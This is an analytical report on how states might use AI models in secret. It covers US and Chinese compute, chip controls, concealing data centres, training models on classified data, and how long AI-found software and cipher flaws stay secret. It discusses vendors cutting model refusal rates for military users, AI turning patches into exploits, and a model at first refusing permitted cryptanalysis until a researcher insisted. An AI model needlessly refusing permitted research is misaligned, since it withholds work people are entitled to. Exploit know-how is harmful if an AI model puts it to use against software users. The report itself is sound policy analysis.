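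Smuggling may explain much of the difference between the 5 and 10 per cent figures for China, since the ownership figures leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That would put the total near 2 million, or a tenth of all the computing power sold. The smuggling estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

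On these figures the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng had guessed twenty times.

Operations per second are a poor measure of how well chips run models, however. To produce each token, a chip must fetch weights from memory and exchange data with other chips, and it often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. Epoch AI has therefore built an index that also counts memory and communication between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The newest chips account for much of the difference, and most of them go to American companies.

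But the national shares could also understate what China can do. An H20 performs far fewer operations per second than an H100, but its memory is slightly faster, so its H100-equivalent rating understates how well it runs finished models. RAND complained in 2025 that China had, until recently, kept receiving chips suited to this work. China has 18 per cent of AI chips by number, almost twice its share of computing power.

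Neither government could simply switch these chips to secret work. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies. If Washington took over both companies, it would get their weights but hardly any chips, so it would have to involve the cloud companies too.

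Those companies already have customers for their chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* forecasts that demand from agents will soon exceed supply and raise the price of using the best models. A secret project that took a million H100-equivalents would worsen the shortage for everyone else. In China, the same project would take half of the country's estimated computing power at the end of 2025, leaving developers such as Moonshot even less for training the next public model.

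### What chip controls do to China

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies can use domestic chips, mainly from Huawei, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028.

Memory is the main bottleneck. AI chips use stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which hold a model's weights beside the processor and deliver them quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. The gap should narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese factories expand, but Nvidia will then get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte, up from about three times in 2026. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028,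 it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

By allowing chip exports, the United States could increase China's computing power faster than Chinese factories can. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if three million H200s went to China in 2026, Chinese factories would need until 2028 or 2029 to supply as much AI computing power themselves. An H200 does as many operations per second as an H100, so those chips would more than double the 2 million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025. In April 2026, Nvidia was preparing to export the H200 to China.

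The controls also do not fully cut China off from computing power. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. American officials are considering technology that reports a chip's location. Chinese customers can also rent computing power in data centres abroad, which Epoch AI says is generally legal under current American rules, subject to checks on who they are and what they use it for. Chinese chips are improving too. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says they already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones.

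These ways around the controls help a commercial developer more than a secret state project. An army that rents chips in Malaysia has to trust the chips' owner with its questions, and the United States could cut off the service. Smuggled chips are safer in this respect because the buyer can keep them in its own buildings. A secret project could also get first claim on the chips China holds legally, though this would slow down Chinese companies.

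The United States and China both depend on Taiwan, where factories package nearly all advanced AI chips. A war there could cut off new supplies and leave each country with only the chips it already owned. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to supply shocks across all semiconductors.

### Falling costs help both the poor and the rich

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain what happens as computing gets cheaper and methods improve. They describe a model's performance Q as a function of the money I that a developer spends on computing power for training:

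Q = f(I)

Spending on computing yields more over time, because a dollar buys more operations and each operation contributes more to performance. This has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less money to reach, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys a better model, which helps the biggest spenders too.

In their example, training a program to classify photographs with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of more than 200-fold. Their long-run trends fit this fairly well. Better methods halved the computing needed every nine months, and the price of a given amount of computing halved about every two years. Together, these trends cut training costs about 3.6-fold a year, or about 160-fold in four years.

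Pilz and colleagues conclude that capabilities spread while the biggest spenders stay ahead. The richest developer reaches a new capability first, and has reached the next one by the time a smaller company can afford the first. They also note that publishing weights lets others skip the cost of training. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3 can use its capabilities without waiting for training to become cheap, but still has to pay to run it.

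The same two effects apply to running models. Suppose two states use the same public model, and the poorer one can afford 100 attempts at a job while the richer one can afford 700, roughly the ratio of China's computing power to America's. If the cost of running the model then falls to a tenth, they can afford 1,000 and 7,000 attempts. The table gives their chances of success.

| Chance per attempt | Poorer state, 100 attempts | Richer state, 700 attempts | Poorer state, 1,000 attempts | Richer state, 7,000 attempts |
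|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99.9% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 50% | 63% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 7% | 10% | 50% |

After the fall in costs, the poorer state can do the easiest of these jobs as well as the richer one, but the richer state now has its old advantage on a job ten times as hard. That matters only if harder jobs are worth doing. For example, once a state has found the one flaw it needed, more attempts are useless. Pilz and colleagues call such limits performance ceilings, and expect smaller developers to catch up wherever one exists. Even there, they think whoever has the most chips could defend itself by running more copies of a model, or faster ones. A country that can check all its software every day is safer than one that can do so once a month, even if both use the same model.

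Epoch AI found that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. The Conffab speaker puts the fall at a factor of 10 to 100 within 6 to 18 months. The cost of a whole task has fallen less, because agents and long reasoning use far more tokens than short answers do.

People who can't afford a server can still run K3 by renting suitable hardware through Vast.ai, a marketplace for chips, and paying only for the time they use. If an attempt at breaking into a company cost $10, a criminal with the public model in the earlier example could buy a 99 per cent chance of success for $4,590. The secret model would cut that to $900, but the saving hardly matters if the prize is worth millions. A large stock of chips gives a state an advantage when it has thousands of jobs to do at once or when each attempt is expensive, but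 it does little to keep others from doing one cheap job.

### Data centres are hard to hide

A state can hide a file of weights much more easily than the buildings it needs to run millions of tasks. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI used satellite images and public documents to assess one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. The images show that builders demolished villages to make room for the campus.

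Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a data centre shows roughly how much power the building can use. In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI combined this with what it knew about the available chips and estimated that the site has 170 megawatts for computing equipment, 81,000 H100-equivalents and a cost of $6.4 billion. Its computing power is about 7 per cent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and could grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. If an independent research group can work this out from public sources, an intelligence agency can presumably do better.

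Smaller operations are easier to conceal. The eight MI355X chips that run one copy of K3 use about 11 kilowatts at full load. Epoch's rule of thumb is that a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, so each copy needs about 22 kilowatts. A hundred copies need 2.2 megawatts and could fit in an inconspicuous building. Ten thousand would need 220 megawatts, more than Horinger's computing equipment uses now. The state could also spread the copies over many sites, because copies of a finished model don't have to communicate. Training is harder to disperse because its chips have to exchange data constantly.

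A government could also run its secret work inside a publicly known commercial data centre. Satellite images show how much power a building can use but not which model it runs or what officials ask it. A rival can use such power estimates to work out roughly how many copies of a model the state could run at once, and so the largest number of attempts it could make, even if the model and the results stay secret.

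## What can training on classified data add?

A state whose models and chips are no better than its rivals' still has records that nobody else has seen. Officials can combine these records with open weights to build a system that outsiders can't reproduce from the weights alone. How much they gain depends on how they connect the records to the model, and on whether that work stays useful when a better model comes out.

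### Retrieval, fine-tuning and practice

Retrieval lets a model use secret documents without being trained on them. Software divides the documents into passages and stores each one with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an analyst asks a question, the software finds the passages closest to it in meaning and adds them to the prompt. The model uses them to answer, and its weights don't change. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) reports that secure systems often delete the questions and answers at the end of a session.

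Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, runs such a system, called Terrier, on its classified network. It lets researchers search more than two million documents, according to *Fetching for knowledge* (Bartman, 2026). The programme's manager calculated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue the laboratory's eight decades of records. Retrieval works well when a few passages contain the answer, but badly when the answer is spread over thousands of reports or was never written down.

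Fine-tuning puts the information into the weights. The three American nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore) have tried a version of this with open-weight models, mostly from Meta's Llama 3 family. Carlson (2026), in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*, explains that existing models have never seen the laboratories' data, and that the laboratories can't easily share documents with one another, which limits retrieval. Each laboratory therefore trains its own copy of the model on its own text and shares only the resulting weights. The project averages the copies, sends the average back to all three laboratories and starts again, for eight rounds in Carlson's tests. In the standard version of this method, a laboratory with more text counts for more:

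w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

Here w₁ stands for the first laboratory's weights after a round of training, and n₁ for the amount of text it used.

The computing costs little. In a run without averaging, training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on two passes through about 2 billion tokens of public scientific papers took 38 hours on 64 AMD chips, or about 2,400 chip-hours. Sandia's first set of its own data had only about 150 million tokens. At the same rate, training on it would take 180 chip-hours, or about $550 if a chip rents for $3 an hour. The staff time needed to prepare the text and test the result is likely to cost far more. Even in the public papers, equations, figures and references caused trouble.

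Reinforcement learning trains a model through practice. An air force could connect a model to its secret simulator of an enemy's radar network, have it plan thousands of flights and reward the plans that get the aircraft through. If training used 10,000 missions with 32 attempts at each, and each attempt took ten minutes in the simulator, the air force would need about 53,000 hours of simulator time. Carlson's team used a cheaper kind of reinforcement learning, in which a language model judges the answers. This produced better models than training on text alone, but cost much more. No government seems to have announced training a language model on a classified simulator.

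| Method | What changes in the model | Main cost | What can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Nothing | Scanning, indexing and checking who may read what | Documents in the library, prompts and logs |
| Fine-tuning | Weights move towards the secret text | Preparing text and testing the result | Facts and passages that users can draw out |
| Reinforcement learning | Weights move towards actions that scored well | Building the simulator and running many attempts | Tactics, and weaknesses of whatever the simulator represents |

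Leaks from reinforcement learning could be the hardest to notice. A model that always sends aircraft past a radar on the same side may reveal a blind spot. A search for memorised text would miss this leak, because the model was never trained on any text about the blind spot.

### Are the weights as secret as the text?

Under the US classification system, set out in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), anyone who summarises a secret in a new document must mark that document at the level of the source. This is called derivative classification. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances, gives the example of a summary that uses a few sentences from a Top Secret report. The whole summary becomes Top Secret, even if everything else in it is less sensitive.

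It is unsettled whether a model's weights count as such a summary. In March 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office, or ISOO (2026), reminded agencies that the usual rules apply to AI, so staff may not enter classified information into a system connected to networks not approved for it. ISOO also told agencies to consider whether a system learns from what users enter or stays fixed. Its notice gives no classification level for a model that has learned from classified information, but Everforth ECS, a contractor, writes that models trained on sensitive data inherit that data's classification.

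One objection is that people write a summary to convey what is in the source, whereas nobody can read a model's weights, and most of the weights may have nothing to do with any particular document. But users can sometimes extract memorised text, and failed attempts don't prove that a model has memorised nothing. A cautious security officer would therefore classify the weights at the level of the most secret document in the training data. A single Top Secret report among 10,000 Secret ones would put the model off limits to everyone with only a Secret clearance.

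The weapons laboratories face the same problem when they exchange weights instead of documents. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* reports that researchers are still working to make sure the shared model doesn't memorise or replicate the data.

A model can produce secrets that were not in its training data. In 2024 Navy captain M. Xavier Lugo, who led a Pentagon task force on generative AI, was writing a classification guide for language models. He explained in DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models* (2024) that someone could combine harmless-looking details, some from maintenance manuals, to work out where a unit would be and when. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024) raises the same concern about TRACLM, a US Army model fine-tuned only on unclassified, publicly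 released text. Restricting access to the Army's model would not remove this risk, because a foreign intelligence service can give the same public details to a public model.

### One model, many compartments

Intelligence agencies divide their secrets into compartments, and analysts see only what they need for their work, not everything at their clearance level. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the AI company Unstructured, told German that if every analyst's assistant knew all of an agency's secrets, "Compartmentalization goes out the window." An analyst who works on Iraq could ask it for the real names of agents in Asia. Retrieval avoids this because the software can check the analyst's permissions before it fetches a document.

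An agency could train a separate model for each combination of compartments that a person might have permission to see. But k compartments have 2ᵏ − 1 combinations, so ten compartments would require 1,023 models. Training one model per compartment would take only ten, but each would have little data to learn from.

*DOMBA* (2024) proposes a compromise in which the documents are divided into two groups, a model is trained on each, and their predictions are combined to stay close to the lower of the two probabilities. If one model gives an agent's name a probability of 90 per cent but the other has never seen it and gives it almost none, the combined system is very unlikely to write the name. General knowledge survives because both models have it. The method works only if no secret appears in both groups, which is difficult to arrange in an archive where reports quote one another.

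Adapters are another way to keep compartments apart. An adapter leaves one of the model's original weight matrices, W, alone and adds a correction:

W′ = W + BA

B is a tall, thin matrix, and A is a short, wide one. A W with 7,000 rows and 7,000 columns contains 49 million numbers, while an adapter of width 16 needs only 224,000. An agency can keep one copy of the public weights and load a small adapter for the compartment an analyst works in. *AdapterSwap* (2024) simulated this with public web pages. Llama-2's perplexity (lower is better) on restricted pages was 2.4 with the right adapter and 15.2 without it. The test used one adapter at a time, so it doesn't show how well the method would handle a question that draws on two compartments.

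An adapter can still leak what it has learned. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes a system in which a digital key determines which adapter answers. The key doesn't change what that adapter has learned, so anyone who steals the key can ask the adapter whatever the key's owner could.

Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, tried to enforce different permissions inside one set of weights. They split 84 of a small Qwen model's weight matrices into ordered pieces, so that an operator could switch off some pieces for a particular user. They then searched for settings that suppressed dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry or hacking. On questions held out from the search, the suppression was at best half as strong as during the search, and for hacking it reversed. Restrictions that were harmless separately could damage the model's fluency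 and other knowledge when combined. The method works only against people who send questions to the model, since anyone who has the weights can retrain it.

For now, retrieval fits need-to-know rules much better than training does, though some legal restrictions still apply to it. *Interim Guidance on Foundation AI models issued by the Intelligence Community* describes American rules that treat fine-tuning a model and connecting it to outside data as separate activities, but limit both for information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

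### Secret networks and secret training data

Many models now run on secret networks, but there is no public evidence that any of the large commercial ones was trained on secret documents. Scale AI, an American company that prepares training data, offered an early military model in November 2024. Its *Defense Llama* (2024) lists military doctrine, international humanitarian law and government policy among the material used to fine-tune Meta's Llama 3. The company also wrote training examples based on the intelligence community's style guides.

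Much of this work went into making the model refuse less often. In DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024), a Scale AI manager said that an officer in an exercise gets very upset when a model recommends a diplomatic solution. In a demonstration, Defense Llama discussed which munition to use on a hardened building near civilians, while another commercial model refused. Officials were already trying Defense Llama on classified networks, but neither account mentions classified training data.

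Anthropic announced a similar product in June 2025. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), these models refuse less often when handling classified material, know more of the languages intelligence agencies need, and understand military documents better. Anthropic built them using customers' feedback and did not mention training on customers' secrets.

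*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that contracts the Pentagon signed with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025 led to the tools now on its classified networks. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract file in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a version of its AI with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the wording.

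GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's most widely used AI service, involves no classified information. It had 1.7 million users by September 2026, out of a workforce of about 3 million. Staff can use its versions of ChatGPT and Grok for sensitive but unclassified work, and OpenAI doesn't train on what they enter into ChatGPT, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

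Other agreements bring commercial models onto secret networks. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that seven companies signed such deals in May 2026. The weapons laboratories already had one. The Department of Energy's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* announced that Los Alamos would run OpenAI models on its Venado supercomputer. Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* notes that Venado had by then moved to a classified network and was helping researchers study how plutonium ages. These models can process secrets in a prompt without storing them in their weights.

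The plan to go further became public in March 2026. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarises an American defence official's account to MIT Technology Review. A company would bring a copy of its model into an accredited data centre and train it there on material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials wanted to try the process first on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images. In July, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) described plans for the kind of facility this training would need, an AI cloud inside data centres approved for secret work.

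The nuclear laboratories may be the first to train models on classified data. Si Hammond, an official at the agency that runs them, told Sandia Lab News that the agency will need a lasting ability to "train, and consistently retrain" models on classified datasets. Carlson's slides list "actual data" from all three laboratories, but neither he nor Sandia Lab News says the data was classified.

Less is public about Chinese programmes. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers at the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science and other institutions had built a military assistant, ChatBIT, on an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. They used about 100,000 records of military dialogue, and it is unclear whether any were secret. The Chinese ministries' proposed ban on exporting models trained on core data suggests they expect such models to exist.

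### How long does a specialised model stay ahead?

Companies have tried the same idea with commercial data. In March 2023 the financial information company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. It beat open models of similar size on financial tasks, but OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier.

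Later that year Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared them in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On questions that require calculations with figures from company reports, GPT-4 answered about 76 per cent correctly and BloombergGPT about 43 per cent. BloombergGPT was still slightly better at picking out the names of people, places and organisations in financial documents. A general model was therefore already better at most tasks than a very expensive specialised one before Bloomberg announced it.

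GPT-4 was a far stronger model to begin with, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data or show that secret data soon lose their value too. Most of Bloomberg's financial text came from web pages that developers of general-purpose models could also collect. Outsiders could compare the models only on public tests, where Bloomberg's own archive gave its model little advantage. GPT-4 could not learn figures that had never left Bloomberg's computers, although it could learn to read a balance sheet from public examples.

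Training on classified data can improve a state's model at general skills or teach it secret facts. If fine-tuning makes the model g points better at a general skill, such as writing intelligence summaries, and new public models improve at that skill by v points a year, they catch up after g/v years. A 5-point gain lasts about four months if public models improve by 14 points a year. Public models make almost no progress on a fact that appears only in a secret file, so that advantage lasts until the fact leaks or becomes outdated.

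Specialised fine-tuning still helps with some skills. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) tested a model that sorts documents into 51 categories, including passwords, medical records and malicious code. The fine-tuned model, which an organisation can run on its own machines, beat commercial models by 15 to 20 percentage points. The commercial models had only instructions, while the local model had trained for these categories. The comparison is fair for an office that needs this exact task done, but it is weak evidence about open-ended intelligence analysis.

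When a better base model comes out, the state has to do the fine-tuning again. Fine-tuning makes small changes to particular weights, and the state can't simply copy those changes into the new model. The new model may have a different number of layers, and even if it has the same shape, a weight in the same position will usually have a different role.

The biggest models need more hardware to retrain. The usual training method needs about 16 bytes of memory for each parameter, so changing all 2.8 trillion of Kimi K3's would take about 45 terabytes, or 350 of the AMD chips in Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer, which has more than 40,000. Training adapters instead would take far less memory. Testing and approval are more likely to cause delays than a shortage of hardware. If a new best open model is released about every 100 days, a state that needs 60 days to retrain, test and approve each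 one will have a specialised version of the latest only 40 per cent of the time.

The Pentagon has already had to change base models quickly. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, it began replacing Claude throughout its classified systems. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying in September that about 90 per cent of the work was done. Michael said that users of Maven, a military data system, preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reported in October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement.

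The Pentagon could give the new models its document libraries and any test questions it had written, but not whatever Anthropic had trained into Claude Gov. Michael said relying on a single model had been a mistake anyway, because the industry leader changes every month or even every week. An agency can switch models more easily if it keeps its secrets in a library than if it has trained them into a model.

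### What rivals can't download

Public weights make it much easier to train a model on classified data. To do this with a closed model, a government has to persuade the developer to bring the weights into a secure building, and the developer can object to how the government uses the result. The weapons laboratories didn't need anyone's permission to start with Llama, and ChatBIT's makers used it without waiting for Meta's permission. A small country with good archives and a few dozen chips can also train an open model on its secrets.

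Because everyone can start from the same weights, a state's advantage comes down to its records. Write Dₛ for what they add to a model's ability on some task, and Dᵣ for what a rival's records add to its own. If both use the best public model, the state's lead is

(F + Dₛ) − (F + Dᵣ) = Dₛ − Dᵣ

F drops out, so in this simple model the lead doesn't shrink as public models improve. In practice, a better AI model may get more out of the same records, or may infer from public sources what was once found only in secret files.

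The two sides may also use different weights. An American weapons laboratory is unlikely to trust a Chinese model with its secrets, and the laboratories' Llama models were well behind the best public ones. Amazon's Ergo scores 14 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's scale, so an American team using Ergo would have to make up that gap before its records gave it any lead over a Chinese team using Kimi.

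The quantity of secret text is small by the standards of AI training. Sandia's 150 million tokens are about one part in 190,000 of the 28.5 trillion used to train GLM-5, so they could hardly make a model generally more intelligent. The value of secret data depends more on whether anyone else could get the same information. The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and China 45, and Chinese engineers can't repeat the American ones. Satellite pictures are easier to match because commercial companies sell them. Intercepted messages may lose most of their value within weeks.

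Training is also easier to justify for some kinds of data than for others. Retrieval may be enough to answer a question about an old weapons test, and it keeps the test report inside its compartment. Training adds more when the useful information is a pattern across thousands of examples that no document describes, such as the sound of a particular class of submarine. An agency can find out which it needs by testing a base model with retrieval and a fine-tuned model on the same questions. If the two do about equally well, the agency has little reason to fine-tune, because it would have to guard the new weights like the archive itself.

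## How long do discoveries made with a secret model stay secret?

When public models catch up with a state's secret one, the state still has whatever it found while it was ahead. That might be a list of flaws in popular software, a weakness in a cipher, a design for an alloy or the contents of a rival's files. Some of these discoveries lose their value within months, while others stay valuable for years after the state has lost its lead.

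Researchers know most about how long software flaws stay secret, because they can count how often two people independently find the same one. A flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to fix it. An agency that finds one can write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. It can keep the flaw secret until somebody else finds it or a repair exposes it.

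### Two estimates from 2017

Suppose every secret runs the same risk of discovery at every moment, at a rate of r per year. The chance that it is still secret after t years is then

e^(−rt)

In the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) estimated this risk from a private research group's collection of more than 200 exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the collection in a year, which makes r about 0.059. At that rate, half of the secrets would still be secret after nearly 12 years.

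The same study reports that exploits last 6.9 years on average, which doesn't fit the simple formula. With a constant r of 0.059, the average would be 1/r, or 17 years. For the average to be 6.9 years, 13.5 per cent of secrets would have to end each year. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers counted, since Ablon has warned that the length of the interval can change the percentage considerably.

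In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used public records instead. Of the 2,679 flaws they looked at in four software projects, nearly all of them serious, 340 (12.7 per cent) had more than one independent finder. The rate was 21.9 per cent for the Android phone system, 14 for the Firefox browser, 10.8 for Chrome and 3.5 for OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. An earlier version of the paper gave rates about three percentage points higher for the two browsers because it wrongly counted some duplicates that Google's testing software had generated automatically or that one person had submitted twice.

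The table treats these figures as yearly rates. The last row is an invented case in which r is twenty times RAND's.

| Source of the rate | Found by others in a year | Still secret after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private stockpile | 5.7% | 94% | 84% | 75% |
| Four public projects | 12.7% | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| Android alone | 21.9% | 78% | 48% | 29% |
| Twenty times the stockpile's r | 69% | 31% | 3% | 0.3% |

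Herr and colleagues rejected RAND's low figure, especially its finding that outsiders rediscover less than 1 per cent of flaws within 90 days. They found that 20 per cent of Android flaws were rediscovered within three months. They objected that only about 127 of RAND's flaws had accurate dates, roughly nine a year, and that nobody else could check the data.

But RAND asked how often the public finds flaws that a skilled private group already has, while Herr and colleagues asked how often any two people report the same flaw. RAND's question is closer to a state's situation, because its sample came from people who collected flaws to use them. Herr and colleagues accept that they can't say how their rates apply to an intelligence agency's stock. Their method also misses anyone who finds a flaw and tells nobody, as a criminal or rival agency would.

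A group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA. Somebody else had already found one of the five serious flaws those tools exploited (20 per cent), but five flaws are far too few to settle the argument.

A constant r is a simplification. On both Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, partly because people stop reporting a flaw once a repair is public and partly because easy flaws are found sooner. If half the flaws in a stockpile are easy to find (r = 2) and half are hard (r = 0.05), the state loses 46 per cent of the stockpile in the first year but only 15 per cent of the remainder in the second. An agency that has held a flaw for five years therefore has some reason to think it will stay secret.

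### What AI does to the rate

If AI made the rate r twenty times as high as RAND's estimate, a state would lose half of its secrets in about seven months. An attack that needs three separate flaws would fail sooner, because repairing any one of them stops it. Its chance of lasting a year would be e^(−3r), or 3 per cent, compared with 84 per cent at RAND's rate.

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2017 studies since models became good at finding flaws, so twenty is only an illustration. The true increase depends partly on how many flaws there are. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws that people can find with current methods, and outsiders find 60 of them a year at random. They will rediscover about 6 per cent of the state's stock each year. If AI lets them find 600 a year, they will rediscover about 60 per cent. But a better model also brings harder flaws within reach. If the state's model can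 find 10,000 flaws and the state's stock is a random sample of those, outsiders who find 600 a year will still rediscover only about 6 per cent of it.

Searches are not random, though, and people who use the same models tend to find the same things. *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, an article from The Decoder, describes security researcher Himanshu Anand's argument that people who find a flaw can no longer assume they are the only ones who know about it. Anand had reported a serious flaw to a company and learned that ten other people had already reported it within about six weeks.

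The number of public discoveries has also jumped. In June 2026, major organisations published around 1,550 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Epoch AI (2026). That was more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Any agency that had been keeping one of those flaws secret could no longer do so.

Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, passes on a warning that attackers now seem able to find a flaw after hearing only a rumour of it. A state that wants to keep a discovery secret therefore has to hide that it has found something, as well as what it found.

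The rate should rise most sharply when public models reach the level of the secret model that made the discovery. In September 2026, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete exploits. If the state's lead lasts L years, and the rate is r₀ during the lead and r₁ afterwards, a secret survives until a later time t with a probability of

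e^(−r₀L − r₁(t − L))

If the lead lasts six months, r₀ is RAND's rate and r₁ is twenty times that rate, about 54 per cent of the secrets would last a year and 17 per cent would last two. The lead protects discoveries only while it lasts, so a flaw that the state finds on the last day of the lead gets no such protection.

### The attack on HAWK

A cipher or signature scheme can contain a mathematical weakness that can't be fixed by rewriting the code. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found one in HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Digital signatures let a computer check who sent a message or software update. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard meant to resist attack by quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Finding the weakness took Mythos Preview 60 hours and about $100,000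 worth of computing.

HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Its security depends on how hard it is to tell how two such grids correspond. Mathematicians had already proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the grid, but nobody knew whether HAWK's grid had one that an attacker could find until Mythos Preview found it. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. Larger keys remain impractical to break, but users would need keys twice as long to get the security they had expected, which removes much of HAWK's appeal.

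Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the next day, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. No one was using HAWK yet, so nobody had to replace it.

A secret project could have kept this finding secret. HAWK would then have stayed in the competition, and if it had won, governments and companies might have come to rely on a scheme with a weakness that one state knew about. At first the state would have gained little, because it still couldn't have broken the larger keys, but it would have had a head start on finding a complete break.

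It is hard to say how long the weakness would have stayed secret. Many companies and universities could afford $100,000, and the researcher who supervised the work was not an expert on lattices. Once a model with public weights matches Mythos Preview in mathematics, many people could run the same search. But they might not choose HAWK or might not succeed. Two of the AI agents looked into the crucial idea, and one dismissed it before the other made it work.

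Mythos Preview's work on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, suggests the same caution. The model sped up the best attack on a weakened version of AES by a factor of 200 to 800, though the full cipher remains safe. It first refused to try, on the grounds that nobody could improve on the existing attacks, and a researcher had to insist several times. The model found the improvement in a week, but two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to check it. A secret project would have the same trouble and could not ask outside experts for help.

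### How a repair gives a flaw away

Publishing a software patch reveals the flaw it fixes, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. Users remain exposed until they install the update. In 2017 the WannaCry worm, which used a flaw from the NSA's leaked stockpile, struck 59 days after the patch came out. Anthropic points out that such comparisons used to be slow work for specialists, which gave defenders time.

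Public models have shortened the time that discoveries made with a secret model stay secret. Ament, Edelman and Barry report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026) that in Epoch AI's Firefox tests, GLM-5.3 needed less than two days and about $1,000 worth of computing for each attack. The team had first spent more than $100,000 on preparation and experiments. It spent about the same amount on similar attempts on Chrome, which failed. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed in late October after Epoch reported it.

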